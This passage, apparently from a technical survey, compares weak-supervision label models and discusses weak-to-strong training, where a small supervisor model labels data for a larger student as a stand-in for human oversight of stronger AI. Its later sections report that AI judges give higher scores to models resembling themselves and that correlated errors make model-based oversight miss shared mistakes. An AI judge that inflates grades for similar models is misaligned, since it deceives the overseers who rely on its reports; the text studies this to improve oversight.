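None of the more complex methods beats a majority vote on average. The triplet method's average is low partly because it scores 11.2 on SemEval, which has nine classes, but it would trail the majority vote even without that task. Seven of the ten methods compared have the best score on at least one dataset. The choice of label model can thus matter far more than whether the model lets a source's accuracy vary with the input, and someone without gold labels can't easily tell which model suits a dataset.

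A newer comparison by Álvarez and colleagues has similar results. Averaged over eight datasets, the majority vote, the triplet method and EBCC are each wrong on 28% to 29% of inputs, and Snorkel on 33%. Álvarez and colleagues' own method is wrong on 18%, but it uses 100 gold labels per dataset. An older method that also uses 100 gold labels is wrong on about 25%, so the gold labels alone don't explain the improvement.

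*Weaker Than You Think* found that training directly on gold labels often works better than such methods. On four of Liger's six tasks, a linear classifier trained on the development labels also did about as well as Liger or better. *Stronger Than You Think* found more favorable results for weak supervision, using harder tasks and more carefully written rules. In many of its settings, ordinary training needed more than 1,000 gold labels to do as well. Neither paper shows whether letting a source's accuracy vary helps, but both suggest comparing any method that does this with a majority vote and with a classifier trained on all the gold labels the method used.

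### Confidence intervals for label probabilities

The ranges that Álvarez and colleagues compute for a label's share of any group also come with a guarantee. The method sets a margin of error for each average it estimates over the dataset, such as a source's error rate. A linear program, which is quick to solve, then finds the lowest and highest shares that keep all the averages within their margins.

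If the margins contain the true averages, the true labels are consistent with the margins, so the true share in any group lies within that group's interval. If all the margins hold at once with 95% probability, the intervals for all groups also hold at once with at least 95% probability. This guarantee applies even if people choose a group after looking at the intervals for others.

The intervals are therefore valid in each region, even if accuracy varies or sources copy one another, but they can be too wide to be useful. A source that is wrong on 10% of the dataset could be wrong on every input in a region that contains 5% of the data, but on at most 20% of the inputs in a region that contains half the data. Álvarez and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals are wide for small groups and when there are few sources.

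Their experiments group inputs by predicted probability or by the share of sources that vote for a label, not by region of the input space. The margins are either 95% intervals for each estimate or one standard error. With a margin of one standard error, the interval for a single estimate would miss the true value about a third of the time. Even with these smaller margins, the intervals contained the true shares in every experiment, which is encouraging, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

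Estimating error rates separately in each region would narrow the intervals but require more gold labels. For a source with an error rate of 25%, 100 gold labels give a standard error of 4 percentage points. If only ten of them fall in a given region, the standard error there is 14 points. Separate estimates also weaken the joint guarantee. With ten regions and 95% confidence in each, the chance that all the intervals hold is only guaranteed to be at least 50%.

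Disagreement alone gives a weaker guarantee that requires no gold labels. When two sources give different labels, at least one of them is wrong. Their error rates in any region must therefore add up to at least their rate of disagreement there:

error₁ + error₂ ≥ disagreement.

In the weak half of the two-halves dataset, two sources disagree on 48% of comments, so their average error rate must be at least 24%. The true rate is 40%. In the strong half they disagree on 18%, which implies an average error rate of at least 9%, close to the true 10%. These lower limits hold whether or not the sources err independently. Disagreement sets no upper limit on the error rate, because sources that always agree could all be wrong. Votes alone therefore can't show that sources are accurate in a region without further assumptions, though they can show that sources are inaccurate there.

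Álvarez and colleagues prove that two sources' error rates can't differ by more than the rate at which the sources disagree, so measuring one source's error rate with gold labels also bounds the other's. If gold labels show that one source is wrong on 10% of the inputs in a region, and another source disagrees with it on 5%, then the second is wrong on 5% to 15%.

### Testing the estimated accuracies

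A good final classifier doesn't show that the estimated accuracies are right. Some studies do check the estimates more directly:

- Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks*, estimate each annotator's reliability on each item without gold labels. They report that the estimates are accurate across items, and that their model detects the least reliable annotators better than earlier methods do.
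- Awasthi and colleagues measured the precision of the votes that ImplyLoss kept, which tests whether its network can separate good votes from bad ones. That network learned from gold labels, however.
- *Where LLM Annotators Fail* reported an estimate close to a language model's true accuracy on PubMed. An average can be right even if the errors in different regions cancel out.
- The Sparse-CHMM paper compared estimated reliability between sources, but not between sentences for the same source.

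A source's accuracy on a single item is hard to measure because one vote is either right or wrong, so a test has to group votes. A test could sort each source's votes by estimated accuracy, divide them into bins, and compare each bin's average estimate with the share of its votes that match the gold labels. It should also include a baseline that gives every input the source's average accuracy, because a varying estimate is useful only if it predicts the source's errors better than that average does.

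## When the source is a single AI supervisor

Most of the label models so far combine several sources, but people who train one AI model on another's labels often use a single supervisor for every label. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version of this setup to simulate a future in which people have to supervise AI systems that are better at the task than they are. In its experiments, run at OpenAI, a small model takes the place of the human supervisors.

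### Learning from a weaker model

Weak-to-strong training has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the supervisor, on gold labels, and let it label new inputs.
2. Fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on these weak labels.
3. For comparison, fine-tune a second copy of the larger model on gold labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The result is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

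gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between supervisor and ceiling. Burns and colleagues found that students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. On 22 yes-or-no language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. In predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student.

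A student can beat its supervisor because it learned a lot in pretraining and needs the weak labels mainly to identify the task. But it also learns some of the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point, as judged by gold labels, would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end.

### Where the supervisor errs

Suppose two supervisors each label 80% of comments correctly. The first makes its mistakes at random, while the second is always wrong on comments about music, which make up a fifth of the data, and always right on the rest. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels sees about four right labels for every wrong one in any group of similar comments, so it can learn the right answer. A student trained on the second's labels sees only wrong labels on music, and more data makes the wrong pattern easier to learn.

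Burns and colleagues note that weak models make errors that depend on the input, which are much harder to deal with than random errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, within its framework, a student trained on biased weak labels doesn't converge to the true function as the data grow.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, ask which errors a student inherits. They study linear students, such as a linear regression on fixed embeddings, and measure mistakes by squared error. In the simplest case, the student copies the part of the supervisor's error that follows patterns it can represent and filters out the rest:

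student's error = A + inherited part of the supervisor's error,

where A is the error that would remain after training on gold labels.

Suppose A is 2, and the supervisor's error of 5 has two unrelated parts, one of 4 and one of 1. A student that inherits only the small part has an error of 2 + 1 = 3 and beats its supervisor, while one that inherits only the large part has an error of 2 + 4 = 6 and does worse. Li and Cai construct a pair of cases with these totals. In one of their simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when errors were structured.

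They also prove that unlabeled data can't always show which case applies. In one example, two sets of true labels fit everything observable without gold labels. Training a student on the supervisor's labels gives the student a squared error 3 lower than the supervisor's under one set and 1 higher under the other. These results cover linear students and synthetic data, and fine-tuned language models may inherit errors differently.

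### One vote per input

The triplet method estimates a source's accuracy from its agreement with other sources, so it can't be used with a single supervisor. Liu and colleagues showed that one vote per input generally isn't enough to identify error rates that depend on the input. Better clusters or embeddings don't help, because they only change which of the supervisor's votes are grouped together.

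More votes could come from other models, repeated runs of the same model, or the student. How much these votes reveal depends on whether their mistakes differ from the supervisor's.

### Votes from other models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Wrong answers chosen at random would have matched 33% and 13% of the time, respectively. After accounting for accuracy and other features, models from the same company matched 2 to 7 points more often.

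With yes-or-no labels, two wrong answers always match, so what matters there is how often both models are wrong at once. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that also works in this case:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach, so independent models score 0. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

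Suppose a supervisor and a second model are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If they were independent, they would agree on 68% of the questions. If they instead agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5, and both are wrong on 12% of the questions rather than 4%. The second model is therefore wrong on 60% of the questions the supervisor gets wrong.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both question sets, the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike. Harder questions seemed to explain little of this trend.

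Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Among the nine judges Kohli tested, the three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. At the panel's average correlation of 0.391, a panel of any size could be worth at most 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6 independent votes. By the same formula, ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset.

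Shared mistakes also mislead people who use one model to grade another. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from other models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. After accounting for accuracy, every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, with correlations between score and similarity of 0.35 to 0.65.

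### More votes from the same model

Asking the supervisor the same question several times is easy, but the samples share the model's misunderstandings. Suppose it answers correctly 95% of the time on four fifths of the inputs and 20% of the time on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 80%. With three samples per input, the triplet method would estimate an accuracy of 92%. On the worse fifth alone, it would estimate 80% instead of 20%, because two samples of a binary label agree equally often at either accuracy.

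Disagreement between samples would still point to the right region, since two samples disagree on 32% of the inputs in the bad fifth and on 9.5% elsewhere. But if the model were always wrong in that region, its samples would always agree and it would look perfectly accurate there.

Different prompts might make a single model's mistakes more varied, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* cites earlier research in which changing the prompt and temperature (the setting that controls randomness) did not make up for the lack of variety in one model's outputs. Kohli also varied the wording, label order and temperature, but applied each change to all nine judges at once. The panel stayed at about 2.2 effective votes under these changes and fell to 1.9 with step-by-step reasoning. This shows that new prompts don't make different models more independent of one another, though it doesn't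 measure how independent one model's answers to different prompts are.

### The student as a second opinion

The student's predictions can serve as another vote, and looking for inputs where the student disagrees with the supervisor's labels resembles Socratic learning. But the student learned from those labels, so it can repeat the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their supervisors at a rate higher than the supervisors' accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70% of inputs and the student agrees with it on 85%, they must share mistakes on at least 15% of inputs.

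Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. But Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's, since future models will probably have learned much about how people behave.

Goel and colleagues measured the copying more closely, using 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 yes-or-no tasks. On average, the supervisors were right 79.2% of the time and the students 82.5%, while the same large student models were right 86.3% of the time when trained on gold labels instead. Where the supervisor was wrong and the gold-trained model was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. In the other 28.1%, it repeated the supervisor's mistake, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the error.

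A large model that has never seen the supervisor's labels should be a more independent check. But the figures Goel and colleagues report imply that the supervisor and the model trained on gold labels were both wrong on about 10.8% of inputs, compared with about 2.8% if their errors had been independent. Some of the excess comes from differences in task difficulty.

Students also gained more on tasks where they resembled their supervisor less before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the accuracy gap between student and supervisor. Goel and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish that lower similarity caused the larger gains.

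### Choosing which weak labels to use

Another approach is to estimate, for each input, whether the supervisor's label is right. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to do this from the supervisor's internal activations at the end of its answer. The network learns from gold labels on a related dataset, and the student then trains only on the supervisor's labels that the network scores highest.

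The table shows accuracy averaged over five sets of multiple-choice questions. Every training method used the same number of labels. The gold labels for the trust function came from a different set of multiple-choice questions.

| Supervisor → student | Untrained student | Random weak labels | Labels on which two supervisors agree | Most trusted labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B → 7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 70.9 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
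| OLMo2 1B → 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 76.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B → 8B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 82.9 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.1 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

The trusted labels worked about as well as gold labels, though with the Qwen models, randomly chosen weak labels worked nearly as well too. Keeping only the labels on which two supervisors agreed helped the OLMo students, but for the Qwen students it did worse than choosing labels at random.

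Uzunoğlu and colleagues also compared the scores with the share of labels that were right, which few papers on label models do. The average gap was 3 points on the multiple-choice questions but 11 and 14 points on two sets of math problems. The scores became less reliable when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple choice to chess puzzles.

Some of the gains come from which examples the network selects rather than from better labels. On chess puzzles, a 14-billion-parameter student solved 44.1% after training on trusted labels and 39.9% after training on gold labels for randomly chosen puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the gold ones, the student solved 43.6%, so selection accounted for most of the 4.2-point advantage over the random gold set.

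*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) instead estimates whether the student model can already answer each question correctly. If a classifier puts the probability above 80%, the student trains on its own label. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. Compared with using every weak label, this raised accuracy by about 2.5 points on each of three datasets, for example from 88.1% to 90.6% on science questions.

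The classifier needs gold labels from another dataset, and these also help the student directly. When Lang, Huang and Li trained the student on both tasks but still used every weak label, accuracy rose by 1.5 points on average. The remaining gain, about one point, comes from choosing and adjusting the weak labels.

Their classifier also shows how such estimates can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Its score measures how well it ranked questions the student could answer above those the student couldn't, with 50 being chance. After training on one set of science questions, it scored 89 on other science questions, 79 on reading comprehension and 48 on math word problems. Training on math problems raised the math score to 69.

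*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between sources to select labels for individual steps of reasoning about genes. The sources are one judge model with three prompts, and several models from the same family that try to complete the reasoning from each step. The method sorts steps by whether the sources agree on the step and whether they usually agree on its 20 nearest neighbors. Training on 100,000 examples chosen for a balanced mix of these categories gave an F1 of about 64.5, compared with 64.0 for all 351,000.

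This saves computation more clearly than it improves accuracy. When a different model wrote the reasoning, the selected examples gave 68.4 or 69.7, depending on the embedding, and the full set gave 70.6. The sources also had access to the true final answer, which most supervisors wouldn't have. Chan and colleagues had no expert labels for the steps, so they couldn't check whether agreement identified the correct steps.

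### What checking costs

With gold labels, we can measure directly where a supervisor is reliable. If its true accuracy in a region is 80%, the standard error from 100 gold labels is √(0.8 · 0.2 / 100) = 4 percentage points, so a 95% interval is about ±8 points. Measuring twenty regions this precisely takes 2,000 gold labels. Halving the width of the intervals takes four times as many, or 8,000.

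That assumes someone can draw inputs from each region. With random checks, a region that contains 1% of the data has a 37% chance of getting none of the first 100 gold labels, and collecting 100 labels from that region would take about 10,000 checks. Li and Cai prove that, for this reason, rare regions can account for most of the checks needed to choose between supervisors.

A second AI judge can replace only some of these labels. Kohli cites a theorem by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), which shows that when a judge evaluates a model at least as capable as itself, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half. The 20 regions would therefore still need at least 1,000 gold labels.

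Uzunoğlu and colleagues spend gold labels on a threshold instead. Among the checked labels with trust scores above some threshold, let r be the share that are wrong and n their number. With probability 1 − δ, the true error rate above that threshold is at most

r + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose the lowest threshold at which this limit was no more than 10%, and it kept 16.1% of the weak labels. If 5% of the checked labels above the threshold are wrong, it takes about 600 of them to bring the limit down to 10% at 95% confidence. Random sampling would need about 3,700 gold labels to get that many above the threshold. The limit also applies only to the average error of the trusted labels, so the error in one region could still be much higher. The stated confidence is somewhat too high because they compared many thresholds without correcting for the multiple comparisons.

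All these calculations assume that someone can produce gold labels. In the future problem that Burns and colleagues had in mind, people may be unable to correctly label the hardest inputs, where a weak supervisor is also most likely to fail.

### Warnings and evidence of safety

An output can be a good reason to check some regions, but it may not be a good reason to skip the rest. Kohli's panel of nine judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items, and its majority vote was right on 63.1% of these and on 90.9% of the unanimous ones. Checking every disputed item would have found 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes but missed the 29 on items where all the judges agreed.

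| Output for a region | As a warning | As evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between models, samples or prompts | Strong: the average error rate is at least half the rate of disagreement | None from low disagreement alone, since mistakes can be shared |
| Disagreement between student and supervisor | Useful: at least one of them is wrong | Weak, because the student learned from the supervisor |
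| Accuracy estimated from agreement, as in Liger | Useful when low | Only if errors are independent and sources beat chance in that region |
| Relative weight, as in WeaSEL | Weak: the source does worse than others, or the end model disagrees with it | None, because every source could be unreliable |
| Trust score learned from gold labels | Useful when low | Only where gold labels from similar inputs confirm the scores |
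| Upper limit on the error rate from gold labels | A high limit may only mean that there are too few labels | Strong when low, if the checked inputs were a random sample of the region |

Someone with a fixed number of gold labels could use the warnings to decide which regions to check first, but should also save some labels for regions without warnings. If they check 100 random examples from such a region and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the supervisor's error rate there is below 3%.
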